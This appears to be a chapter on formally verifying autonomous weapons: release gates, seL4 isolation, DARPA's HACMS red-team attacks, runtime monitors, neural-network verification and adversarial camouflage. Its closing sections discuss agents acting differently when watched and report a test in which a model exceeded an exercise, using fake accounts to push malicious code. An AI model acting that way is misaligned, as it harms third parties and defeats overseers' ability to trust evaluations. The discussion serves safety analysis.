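Even a perfect gate is useless unless every path a command can take to the firing circuit passes through it. Engineers can check this on a diagram of the drone's components, with an arrow wherever one component can send data to another or change its memory. They delete the gate and look for any remaining route to the firing circuit. A maintenance port that lets technicians test the weapon on the ground would be such a route.

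The gate must also control what the command contains. Suppose the gate approves a shot at a truck, and the weapon then reads the target's coordinates from memory that the decision program can still change. A fault in the decision program could replace the truck's coordinates with those of a bus, and the weapon would fire at a target the gate never checked. To prevent this, the gate can keep its own copy of the coordinates and send that copy to the weapon.

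The diagram is reliable only if it shows every connection in the running software. seL4 can enforce this. Its integrity proof shows that a program can modify only the data that the access policy allows it to, and another proof shows that no program can gain more access than the policy allows. In *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a quadcopter built on this idea. One small component checks that each message comes from the ground station, and only that component is connected to the software that communicates with the flight computer. A hacked camera program therefore cannot send its own commands to the flight computer.

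That argument assumes that the small component works correctly, just as an argument based on a release gate assumes that the gate works correctly. The isolation and the gate need separate proofs.

seL4 also cannot block a path that lies outside the computer it runs on. Fisher and colleagues recount experiments on a car in which researchers plugged into one port and could replace the software on any of its networked computers. If a drone's weapon accepts commands from a shared network, every computer on that network is a possible path to it. A separate wire from the gate would be simpler to defend. Another option is for the weapon to accept only commands that carry the gate's cryptographic signature.

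### A helicopter under attack

The US military's research agency, DARPA, tested this kind of isolation on real aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012. Researchers first experimented on a small quadcopter, then applied the results to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without pilots.

DARPA first hired professional hackers, the "red team", to attack the original vehicles. They had six weeks and access to the documentation and source code. They took over the quadcopter in flight by telling it to ignore its operator and then crashing the operator's computer. Klein and colleagues report that the red team could also have crashed the Little Bird or sent it anywhere they liked.

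The researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software. They proved that it had no memory errors, which hackers often exploit, and that it discarded every malformed or unauthenticated message. They also proved that every valid message that reached the quadcopter would eventually take effect. This proof set no deadline, so a similar proof for a weapon would not show that the weapon stops firing promptly when the commander withdraws authorisation.

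After another six weeks with full access to the new code, the red team could not break in. In the next phase, the researchers used seL4 to divide the mission computer into two partitions, one for the critical software and one for an unverified camera application. They gave the red team complete control of the camera partition on both vehicles. The red team destroyed the quadcopter's camera application in flight but could not get out of the partition or disrupt the flight.

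In February 2017 the Little Bird helicopter flew a mission near Mesa, Arizona, while malicious camera software and a virus from a maintenance worker's USB stick attacked its mission computer. The attack compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter still flew safely. Klein and colleagues mention one safety pilot on board, while DARPA's *HACMS* mentions two test pilots. Boeing engineers who were not specialists in formal methods did most of the work to adapt the helicopter.

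DARPA writes that the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to remain stuck in their partition. The guarantee depends on the programme's assumptions, which included correct hardware. The red team's remit also excluded physical attacks on the quadcopter. An enemy who recovers a crashed drone can open it up, so a weapon would need protection against such attacks. The researchers proved correctness only for the parts of the vehicles' software on which security depended most.

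The properties that Fisher and colleagues report concern memory, messages and flight. None is a rule about firing, although the HACMS programme studied how its tools might help networked weapon systems. The programme is good evidence that a proof can protect a small component from the rest of an aircraft's software, which is the protection a release gate needs.

DARPA has since applied the tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. Hackers at the DEF CON conference failed to break into the quadcopter in August 2021, as Gernot (2021) reported on the seL4 mailing list. Thirteen years after HACMS began, the work had moved towards the Reaper, a drone that can carry missiles (*US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). The aim is again to keep hackers out, which is only part of keeping a weapon within its ROE.

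### Handing control to something simpler

Much of a drone's software is too complex to prove correct, but runtime assurance offers a way to use it anyway. A complex controller flies the drone while a simple runtime monitor tracks its behavior and switches control to a simple fallback before the drone breaks a limit. Engineers then need to verify only the monitor, the fallback and the switch between them.

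The difficult part is choosing when to switch. Suppose the patrol drone can hover, and its fallback is to brake to a halt before it leaves its assigned area. The monitor has to switch while the distance to the boundary is still at least

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} + v\,T$$

where $v$ is the drone's speed towards the boundary, $a$ is how hard it can brake, and $T$ is the longest possible time between a check and the start of braking. At 30 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.3 seconds, $d$ is 99 metres. If a tailwind halves the braking, it rises to 189 metres. The proof is only as good as the assumed braking, which someone has to measure in flight.

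HACMS added a monitor of this kind to the Little Bird, a geofence that overrode other software to keep the helicopter inside a set area. The researchers proved that the geofence code was correct and used seL4 to protect it from tampering. Malware could then not take the helicopter out of that area, whether a maintenance worker loaded it or it was already installed on a new camera. On the patrol drone, a geofence like this would enforce the half of the first rule that concerns the drone's own position.

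Monitors must also stay correct when they are translated into machine code. NASA writes monitors for experimental drones and rovers in a language called Copilot, whose compiler turns each monitor into C. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, present CopilotVerifier, a tool that checks the compiler's output for each monitor and shows that, for any inputs, the C code raises the same alarms at the same steps as the original monitor.

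The proof works by induction. The tool first shows that the monitor and the C code start in matching states. It then shows that if they match at one step, they also match at the next, so they match at every step. For a thermostat that averages its last five temperature readings, the second part consists of 44 small proofs, which the tool completes automatically.

Scott and colleagues built the tool in just under a year and found several bugs in the compiler. One bug made a function return 1 when its input was 0, though it should have returned 0. They also applied the tool to an algorithm that detects when a drone is too close to another aircraft, and to safety monitors from experimental flights.

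For a weapon, the proof's most important limit is that it doesn't cover what happens after an alarm. The C code responds to an alarm by calling a function that the rest of the system has to supply, and CopilotVerifier uses an empty stand-in for that function. On the patrol drone, the proof would show that the monitor calls "lock the weapon" at the right moment, but not that the weapon locks. The proof also stops before the final machine code, so it still relies on an ordinary compiler to produce that code correctly.

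### When holding fire is dangerous

The patrol drone's natural fallback is to hold fire. Holding fire may lose a military advantage, but the commander can usually order another attack.

Locking a weapon that protects people can endanger them. Suppose a ship's automatic gun detects a missile 3 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres per second. The gun has ten seconds to stop it. If a monitor locks the gun because of a false alarm, the crew may die.

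Even rare false alarms add up over repeated checks. If the monitor makes 20 checks in those ten seconds, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, it will wrongly lock the gun in about 2 per cent of attacks. Requiring two alarms in a row would cut this to about 0.002 per cent, but a gun with a real fault could then keep firing for another half-second. The improvement would also be much smaller if one faulty sensor tended to cause several false alarms in a row.

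An enemy may trigger alarms on purpose. A monitor that locks a weapon when its reported position jumps is sensible, but it gives the enemy a reason to interfere with satellite navigation.

Handing control to a person works only if the person has a connection to the weapon and enough time to understand the situation, and ten seconds is not long. A better fallback for the gun might be a narrower set of rules, such as firing only at fast, low objects heading straight for the ship. This mode would be new software that needs its own proof. The gun could still hit the wrong target, so the commander should decide which risk to accept before the mission. Engineers can then prove that the gun enters the chosen mode when the monitor raises an alarm, but not that the mode is safe for everyone.

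### AI and the cost of proof

Until recently, proofs took so much work that it made sense to verify only the most critical code. Fisher and colleagues report that proving the seL4 kernel correct took 11 person-years, and that the team spent another nine improving its methods and tools. Designing and writing the kernel had taken only two.

AI has made some proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. For each of the 239 entry points, which were test programs that feed data to a library, Claude proved that the program would exit normally,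 without a crash or a memory error, for any input under 64 megabytes. Rocq, a proof assistant, checked every proof.

The comparison with seL4's 20 person-years is uneven because the proofs establish different things. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification describes, while the library proofs show mainly that programs do not crash. A proof that a release gate does not crash would not rule out a gate that approved every shot. But the library proofs do cover compiled code, and most of that code already existed. Fisher and colleagues had advised against verifying existing code because it was much harder than writing the code and the proof together.

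*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof that covers a complete Linux program, including its built-in standard library, for the x86 processors common in ordinary computers. The proof does not rely on the compiler. The project combines AI models with guidance from human experts.

Claude's proofs came to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). Nobody has to read them, because the proof assistant checks each step, but people do have to read the specification and the assumptions. If engineers asked an AI system to prove that the faulty distance check from the start of this section is correct, it could succeed by assuming that no target is ever within 515 metres of a hospital, and the proof assistant would accept the result. Engineers should therefore settle the specification and the assumptions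 in advance and not let the system change them.

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that proofs now take less effort, so the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling. This seems right for rules of engagement. AI can probably help a lot with the links between the model and the machine code, where the goal is clear, but it is less help with deciding what counts as surrender.

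### Proving it again after an update

Weapon software changes often. How much of the proof engineers have to redo after an update depends on what has changed:

| What changes | What engineers have to redo |
|---|---|
| The decision program | Its own tests; the gate's proof still holds if seL4 isolates the gate |
| The gate's code | The proofs that link the model to the machine code |
| The compiler | The proof that the machine code matches the C code |
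| Connections between components | The search for paths around the gate |
| The processor | The machine-code proof and the hardware tests |
| A boundary or safe distance | A check of the new value; no new proof if the old one covered every value |

The last row is useful because ROE can change during a mission. Scott and colleagues treated the distance limits in their aircraft monitor as inputs, so their proof holds for any limits, including wrong ones. Someone still has to check that the limits are correct.

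Much of the work of repeating a proof can be automated. Fisher and colleagues explain that engineers can rerun a proof after a change, and the tools will find the places that need repair. Weaker properties can be checked quickly. Facebook's tool INFER, which checked only for certain kinds of bugs, such as failures to release memory, took four hours to analyse all the code in the company's phone apps but less than ten minutes for a single change. If AI does the repairs, it may become practical to redo much stronger proofs for every update.

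US military rules do not yet seem to rely on this. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes an instruction that took effect in September 2026. The instruction treats AI-generated code as "unverified input" and subjects it to the same kinds of review and security testing as handwritten code. A human must approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, and developers remain accountable for the result.

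These requirements make sense for the gate's code. But if they applied to AI-written proofs, people could have to review millions of lines that a proof assistant has already checked. It would be more useful to confirm that the specification has not changed, that the proof contains no new assumptions, and that it applies to the exact version of the code going into the weapon.

Sometimes a repair will be urgent but its proof will not be ready. If engineers discovered the faulty distance check during a war, the commander could redraw the assigned area to exclude everything within 515 metres of a hospital. As long as the code that checks the area is sound, the drone could keep operating under these tighter limits until the engineers finish proving the new gate.

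## What can be proved when a neural network identifies the target?

Even a gate with a complete proof, from the model to the machine code, allows a shot at whatever the perception system labels a permitted target. On the patrol drone, *Identified* comes from a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers called parameters. Engineers give a computer example images with the right labels, and it adjusts the parameters until the program labels most of the images correctly. Arkin's governor and the 3,072-state model both relied on correct identification, but a network can mislabel even a fresh, sharp image.

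### Nobody can define a combatant in pixels

To prove that a network always recognises combatants, engineers would need a specification that settles, for every possible image, whether it shows one. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) explains why they can't write such a specification even for pedestrians. Engineers can specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres" precisely and program it with radar or laser sensors, but nobody has a complete list of the conditions that make something a pedestrian. A standing figure with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs is almost certainly a pedestrian, but that description excludes a person in a wheelchair. Nearly all pedestrians are under eight feet tall, but that doesn't distinguish them from dustbins.

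"Combatant" is harder because the image may not contain enough information to decide. A farmer who carries a rifle to protect livestock and a fighter without a uniform can look identical from the air. If two scenes produce the same image but need different labels, no program that receives only the image can get both right, however much it is trained.

*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) describes a circular problem in which engineers use machine learning because they cannot write the definition down, and then need the definition to verify the network. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025), the most common substitute is to require the network to give the right label to every image that differs only slightly from a training image. This requirement does not cover images unlike the training data.

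*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses a second network to define the object that the first must respond to. Engineers might train one network to recognise stop signs, then try to prove that a driving network slows the car whenever the sign network detects one. For a weapon, such a proof would show that the two networks' outputs agree, but both could be wrong. If neither was trained on images of muddy ambulances, both might classify one as a troop carrier.

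*CAMUS* (2019) uses a simulator that records exactly where it placed each pedestrian. The proof covers the images the simulator can produce. In a proof about a weapon, "combatant" would mean whatever the simulator's designers drew as one.

Engineers can write partial specifications, such as that nothing shorter than four metres is a tank. A gate could use a rangefinder to check an object's length and block some of the network's mistakes, but an ambulance longer than four metres would pass.

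### How a proof about a network works

For a narrower claim, engineers choose a set of inputs $P$ and a set of forbidden outputs $Q$. The verification problem, as *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) defines it, is to decide whether the network $N$ can turn any input in $P$ into an output in $Q$:

$$\exists\, x \in P \ \text{ such that }\ N(x) \in Q\,?$$

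If such an input exists, it is a counterexample. If none exists, the property holds for every input in $P$.

Much of the difficulty comes from a very simple function. In a common design, each artificial neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total through $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which replaces negative totals with zero. Suppose a toy network has one input $x$ between −1 and 1, and two neurons:

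$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

The engineers want to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron can reach 1 on its own, so a quick estimate gives only $y \le 2$, which is too loose to prove this. A verification tool then splits the problem into two cases. If $x$ is zero or more, the second neuron outputs 0, so $y = x$, which is at most 1. If $x$ is negative, the first neuron outputs 0, so $y = -x$, which is also at most 1.

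With 300 neurons, there could be $2^{300}$ combinations to check, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Useful tools calculate tighter estimates so they can skip most of these combinations.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of neural networks built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for pilotless aircraft. The system's developers had stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, and were exploring replacing the table with 45 small networks that would take up less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 neurons. It takes five numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to "strong right". Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but this could not rule out bad advice in encounters they had not simulated.

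One property required the network to advise a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Proving this for a single network took more than five hours. The tool also found a case in which a network's advice differed from the original table's. In another test, 35 of 36 networks violated a property, but the researchers judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so the property was too strict.

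Researchers could write these properties because the inputs were already distances, angles and speeds. A camera supplies only pixel brightness. So ACAS Xu is a good precedent for verifying the patrol drone's decision program, but a poor one for its perception system.

### What the tools could prove in 2026

The tools have improved enormously since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, each within a limit of about two minutes. Some of these had originally taken days. Across the main part of the competition, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94 per cent, by finding either a proof or a counterexample. These are some of its results:

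| Network | Property | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 13,000 parameters | Ten rules for collision advice | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGGNet-16, 138 million parameters | Same label after changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small object detector, images of 52 × 52 pixels | At least one box still finds the object | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Image classifiers trained to be provable | Same label if colour values change by up to 1, 2 or 8 steps out of 255 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
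| Vision transformers, up to 76,000 parameters | Same label if colour values change by up to 1 step | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | Same label if colour values change by up to 1 to 15 steps | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The tool completely solved the largest network, so size alone is no longer a barrier. But the object detector, which is closest to what a weapon needs, was a simplified version of a real one. A full-HD camera image has about 770 times as many pixels as the detector's input. The transformers, a design many current detectors use, were tiny.

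The properties are also very modest. In one group of problems, the task was to determine whether an indoor robot would still recognise an object after its camera moved by a hundredth of a millimetre or turned by less than a thousandth of a degree. The winner settled 99 of 100, but a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers a hundredth of a millimetre in half a millionth of a second.

The tools can also be wrong. The fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one. A lower-ranked tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. Those proofs may be right, but the people who set the problems had removed most cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that the test may not expose faulty tools. The organisers eventually want every tool to output a proof that other software can check,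 and weapon engineers should probably require this already.

### A robust label can still be wrong

Most of the image problems in the competition concern local robustness. Engineers take one image $x_0$ and ask whether the network gives the same label to every image close to it:

$$\|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \ \to\ N(x) = N(x_0)$$

The left side means that no colour value differs from the original by more than $\varepsilon$. A photo of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and if each can change by up to two steps in either direction, there are about $10^{2147}$ variants, but none of them shows the vehicle from behind. Even moving the whole picture one pixel to the side can produce an image outside this set, because many values can change by far more than two steps.

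Robustness does not imply correctness. If a network labels a muddy ambulance a troop carrier, a verification tool may well prove that the network gives the same wrong label to every similar image.

Researchers therefore also measure certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the label is both correct and provably robust. On a standard set of small photos in ten classes, one network that Ladner and colleagues describe labelled 83.5 per cent correctly, but its certified accuracy for changes of two steps was 66.0 per cent. A network trained to tolerate changes of eight steps labelled 57.2 per cent correctly, and its certified accuracy for those changes was 35.5 per cent. Training for larger changes seems to reduce ordinary accuracy a lot. These results cover only a sample of photos, so engineers need statistics to draw any conclusion about a new one.

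No useful classifier can be robust around every image. If engineers gradually blend a picture of a troop carrier into a picture of an ambulance, the label has to change at some point, and next to that point a tiny difference in the image is enough to change it. Katz and colleagues described a global version of robustness, which limits how much the network's scores can change between any two similar inputs. They could prove it only for small networks, and even a proof would not show that any score was right.

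### Rare targets and rare mistakes

Without a proof of correctness, engineers have to estimate how often the network is wrong, and the answer depends on who is in the area. Suppose there are 1,000 people in it, of whom 10 are combatants. The network flags 95 per cent of combatants and mistakenly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. On average it flags 9.5 combatants and $0.01 \times 990 = 9.9$ other people, so the share of flags that are right is

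$$\frac{9.5}{9.5 + 9.9} \approx 49\%$$

The same network labels about 99 per cent of the 1,000 people correctly. If 500 of the people were combatants, it would flag 475 of them and 5 civilians, so 99 per cent of its flags would be right. A test with equal numbers of combatants and civilians can therefore be very misleading about how many flags would be right in a village where almost everyone is a civilian.

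For 99 per cent of the flags to be right in that village, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. Showing this by testing takes a lot of trials. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no false alarm in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, engineers need

$$(1 - 0.0001)^n \le 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge 29{,}956$$

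That is about 30,000 trials without a false alarm, each with a person the drone should not flag. One false alarm raises the number to about 47,000. A video camera records 30,000 frames in 17 minutes, but if they all show the same few people, they count as far fewer independent trials.

Even a false-alarm rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 may be too high for a large force. If its drones check 10,000 civilians, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63 per cent.

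Public evidence from military tests is far thinner than this. *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes a trial of automatic guidance in which a team passed if its drone hit the target in at least two of three attempts. Six of seven manufacturers passed. A drone with a 50 per cent hit rate would have an even chance of passing. The pass mark also counted only hits, so passing does not show how often a drone would attack the wrong thing. Such a test may be good enough for a country that needs drones quickly, but it cannot support a claim about compliance with ROE. Results in combat are also uncertain. Developers claim a hit rate of 80 per cent, while front-line commanders report mixed results, according to *Forbes: Ukrainian AI drones claim 80% hit rate* (Euromaidan Press, 2025).

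### When the enemy chooses the images

All of these calculations assume that the trials resemble real use. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) measured how far a detector's performance can drop when they do not. The team, mostly from the Dutch research organisation TNO, trained a detector on 360 photos of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. For finding vehicles and naming their type, it scored 86.6 out of 100 on new photos of uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on photos of camouflaged ones.

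Most of the camouflaged vehicles were still clearly visible, so the main difficulty was telling similar types apart, such as the Russian T-90 tank and the American M1A2. A drone that confused those two could fire at its own side.

The researchers then used an image generator to add camouflage to some of the training photos, which raised the overall score to 69.9. The score for vehicles under foliage rose from 54.1 to 74.2, but the score for multi-spectral camouflage, a specialised military type, fell from 75.4 to 70.9. Adapting the generator to multi-spectral camouflage and using more of its images raised that score to 79.8, but the overall score fell to 64.9. The results varied between training runs, so the smaller differences may be partly chance. Still, engineers who improve a network for one condition need to retest it in the others.

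Enemies also change conditions on purpose. The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (June 2026) reported that Russia had painted military vehicles with vivid stripes to confuse Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys of the laboratory explained that the vehicles no longer look like the images in the network's training data. He expected any one paint scheme to work only briefly, until engineers retrained the network on thousands of images of striped vehicles.

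Other patterns exploit the network more directly. *VFACamou* (2026) presents clothing designed to fool both a drone's detector and human observers. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) builds patterns from a fixed set of camouflage colours and tests them on four versions of a popular detector. An error may occur only once in 10,000 random scenes, but an enemy who finds out what causes it can reproduce it every time.

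Most of this research is about hiding soldiers and vehicles. A drone that overlooks a soldier may fail in its mission, but it has not broken its ROE. It may break them when something protected looks like a target. An enemy might try to create this confusion, for instance by disguising military trucks as a common type of civilian lorry so that engineers retrain the network to attack lorries.

Retraining also weakens the statistical evidence. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* notes that target-recognition models need continuous updates with real-world data as enemies change their methods. Each update produces a different network, and the old trials are only indirect evidence about the new one. At 100 independent trials a day, 30,000 trials would take 300 days, much longer than the enemy is likely to keep the same paint scheme.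 Engineers can test faster by reusing recorded images, but the recordings will not include methods the enemy has not yet used.

### Ways to make identification more reliable

The ship's gun does not need a neural network if it fires only at fast, low objects heading straight for the ship, because it only has to measure their height, speed and direction. However, it then cannot fire at slow targets, and a friendly aircraft might still meet the conditions.

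Some drones avoid much of the recognition problem by having an operator choose the target, so that the network only has to follow it. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) describes machine vision that memorises an image of a target and locks on to it, even if it moves. But the operator needs a working link until the drone locks on, and CSIS puts the average recognition range in combat at about one kilometre. Jamming can break the link before then, which is one reason to let the drone choose for itself. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* reports that in October 2025 Ukrainian forces intercepted a Russian drone, the V2U, that identifies and selects its own targets.

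**Restricted areas.** A commander can make more of the network's flags correct, without changing the network, by sending the drone only where most people are combatants. In the example with 500 combatants and 500 others, 99 per cent of flags were right. If 10,000 refugees then arrive, the network flags another 100 people by mistake and the figure drops to 82 per cent. A runtime monitor that checks only the software would not raise an alarm, because the software has not failed, so someone has to keep watching who is in the area.

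**More sensors.** Suppose the drone in the village with 10 combatants gets a second sensor with the same error rates, and both must flag a person. If their errors are independent, both flag 9.0 combatants and 0.1 other people, so about 99 per cent of these flags are right. The drone now misses about one combatant in ten, up from one in twenty. But independence is a strong assumption. If the second sensor repeats half of the first one's false alarms, only 65 per cent of the flags they share are right. A heat camera would probably not help with the muddy ambulance, since an ambulance has a hot engine too. Radar can also be deceived. *SAIPAS* (2025) simulates physical attacks on radar target recognition that are meant to work from different viewing angles.

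Like Arkin's governor, the gate can hold fire unless the network's confidence score reaches a set minimum, which also fits the legal duty to verify targets. The drone will then fire less often, and an enemy can protect real targets by making them look slightly odd. More seriously, the score is not a reliable probability. A network can be highly confident about an image unlike anything in its training data, which is when the drone most needs to hold fire.

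Conformal prediction is meant to measure a network's uncertainty and give a statistical guarantee. Engineers run the network on labelled images it was not trained on and use its errors to set a threshold. For a new image, the program uses this threshold to output a set of possible labels, which contains the true one in, say, 99 per cent of cases. Two tools in the 2026 competition used conformal prediction, partly because these methods can handle larger networks than exact proofs can. The guarantee holds only if the new images come from the same source as the labelled ones, so striped paint can invalidate it.

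The 99 per cent guarantee is also an average over all images, including those that never lead to a shot. Suppose the drone examines 1,000 objects and the true label is missing from 10 of the sets. The drone fires only when "armoured vehicle" is the sole label in the set, which happens 20 times. All 10 errors could be among those 20, so half the shots could be at the wrong target while the guarantee still held. To limit the share of wrong shots, engineers have to calibrate on cases in which the drone would fire. Those cases are much rarer, so collecting enough of them takes far longer.

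## How does verifying a general-purpose agent's strategic reasoning differ?

The patrol drone's neural network only labels what the camera picks up. A general-purpose agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that plans and acts on open-ended tasks. A headquarters might tell one to "keep the border quiet this week" and let it move drones, send messages and search intelligence files. The agent would then have to reason strategically, that is, choose actions partly by predicting how other people will respond. Engineers can still put a release gate between the agent and the weapons, and the gate's proof still holds. But the gate only checks shots, so it doesn't check most of what the agent does, such as moving drones and sending messages.

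| | The drone's release gate | A general-purpose agent at a headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Five conditions on one release | No agreed definition of an acceptable strategy |
| Actions | Release or block | Any message, and anything its tools can do |
| Environment | Five facts that may change at any time | Officers, civilians and an enemy who react to it |
| Program | Explicit rules, short enough to read | Billions of trained weights |

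The gap in the first row is hard to fill with a list of bans. A ban on all deception would rule out tactics that the law of war allows. Under Additional Protocol I, an army may use decoys and spread false information about its plans, though it may not pretend to surrender in order to kill. A ban on escalation is also hard to specify, because moving troops to a border can deter an attack or provoke one, and experienced officers may disagree about which will happen.

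The gate has two possible outputs, whereas a 200-word message drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has $10^{800}$ possible versions. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to list, and a harmful message can use the same words as a harmless one. For example, "We will be at the bridge at six" might be an offer of talks or a threat.

The environment causes a subtler problem. In the drone's 3,072-state model, the engineers let all five facts change freely, so the model covered everything that could happen. If they model people the same way, anyone can do anything, and the neighbouring country can invade in response to a weather report. Hardly any strategy is safe in such a model. To prove something useful, the engineers have to assume limits on how people respond, and people may not keep to them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives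 a civilian example: if drivers get used to self-driving cars and become more aggressive around them, the cars' past safety record may no longer apply.

The Liverpool aircraft agents stored their beliefs as explicit statements, so researchers could prove things about what an agent believed when it acted. A language model doesn't store its beliefs this way. It can write out its reasoning, but that text is also an output, and researchers would have to show that it matches the computation that picks the action. The tools for verifying neural networks cannot do this, since they prove only modest properties, mostly of much smaller networks.

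### Five permitted acts in one night

Suppose the agent at the headquarters does the following, and the ROE permit each act.

| Time | What the agent orders | Why the ROE permit it | What the neighbour notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22:00 | Six armed drones move to within 2 km of the border | Patrols may use all of the country's own airspace | Armed drones are gathering |
| 23:00 | Ammunition goes to the forward units | Resupply is routine | Trucks are heading for the front |
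| 00:30 | A jammer disables a surveillance drone that has strayed over the border | Units may jam intruders | It can no longer see what is happening |
| 01:15 | Targeting radars switch on | Units may track unidentified aircraft | Radars are following its planes |
| 02:00 | A call on the hotline goes unanswered until morning | No rule requires an answer at night | Nobody will explain |

The neighbour concludes that an attack is coming and fires first. The ROE permit fire at anyone attacking the country's own forces, so the release gate correctly approves the return fire. The two countries are now fighting, even though the agent has not broken any rule.

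Drafters could add a rule about the sequence, such as "no more than two of these five acts in any 24 hours". This is easy to write in temporal logic, and a runtime monitor could enforce it with a counter. But the agent could have a similar effect with acts that are not on the list. If the ROE permit 20 kinds of act, there are 15,504 ways to choose five of them. A program can list them quickly, but people have to decide which ones are provocative, and that depends on the circumstances. The first four acts might worry nobody during an exercise announced a month earlier.

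The exception for self-defence makes verification harder because it depends on what the other side does, which the agent can influence. An agent whose goal fighting would advance could provoke an attack to gain permission to fire, and a clumsy agent could provoke one by accident. The formula treats both cases like an unprovoked attack. Wargames with language models may reveal some of these sequences, but only those that occur during play.

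### Rules that take more than one run to check

A run is one complete history of what a system does. A person can judge the five-condition rule from a single run by looking at each shot in turn. If the agent breaks the limit of two acts in 24 hours, the log of that run is also enough to prove it.

Checking that an agent behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching requires comparing at least two runs. Suppose the patrol drone twice meets a permitted target, with all five conditions satisfied. It holds fire when an inspector is connected to its data link and fires when nobody is connected. Both runs comply with the ROE, which allow the shot without requiring it, so an investigator who studied either run alone would find nothing wrong. The investigator would have to compare the two to see that the drone's behaviour depends on the inspector.

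Computer scientists call a requirement on a set of runs a hyperproperty. This one says that for every two runs $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$:

$$\text{same inputs except } \textit{Watched} \ \to\ \text{same actions}$$

Engineers can check this for the drone with a model checker that runs two copies of the program side by side, with the same inputs but different values of *Watched*, and searches for a state in which they act differently. Better still, they can build a gate that makes no random choices and has no input revealing who is connected, so that the requirement holds automatically.

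A program that makes random choices needs a looser requirement: anything it might do unwatched, it might also do while watched. Code can break this requirement even when the model it was built from meets it. Suppose the engineers' model lets the drone either fire or hold fire at a permitted target, whether or not it is watched. The programmer then writes code that always holds fire when watched and always fires when not. The code does only what the model allows, so the proofs linking the model to the machine code still hold, but the drone now fires only when unwatched. This can't happen with a rule about single shots, because removing some of a system's possible runs never adds a bad one.

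Language models usually generate text partly at random, so testers have to compare probabilities. Testers also can't change *Watched* without changing something else, because the clue that reveals a test might be an invented company name or an oddly tidy set of files.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how much one model's behaviour varied between runs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had a real internet connection and ran without the usual safeguards against hacking. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. At one point it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious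 Code* (2026). If the true rate is nine in 43 and the runs are independent, a tester who stopped after five runs would have a 31 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong.

XenoSpectrum also reports that newer models behaved better, and that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was improved training or the models' awareness of being evaluated. Repeating the same test can't settle this, because the models would behave well under either explanation. Testers need runs that contain no sign of a test, possibly many of them. If a model misbehaved in one in 100 such runs, they would need about 300 runs for a 95 per cent chance of catching it at least once.

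### Can the agent force an outcome?

Some requirements concern what an agent could bring about, whether or not it ever does so. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) adds an operator for this to ordinary temporal logic. The formula $\langle\langle A \rangle\rangle \varphi$ means that the team $A$ has a joint strategy that makes $\varphi$ true whatever everyone else does. A headquarters might ask for this:

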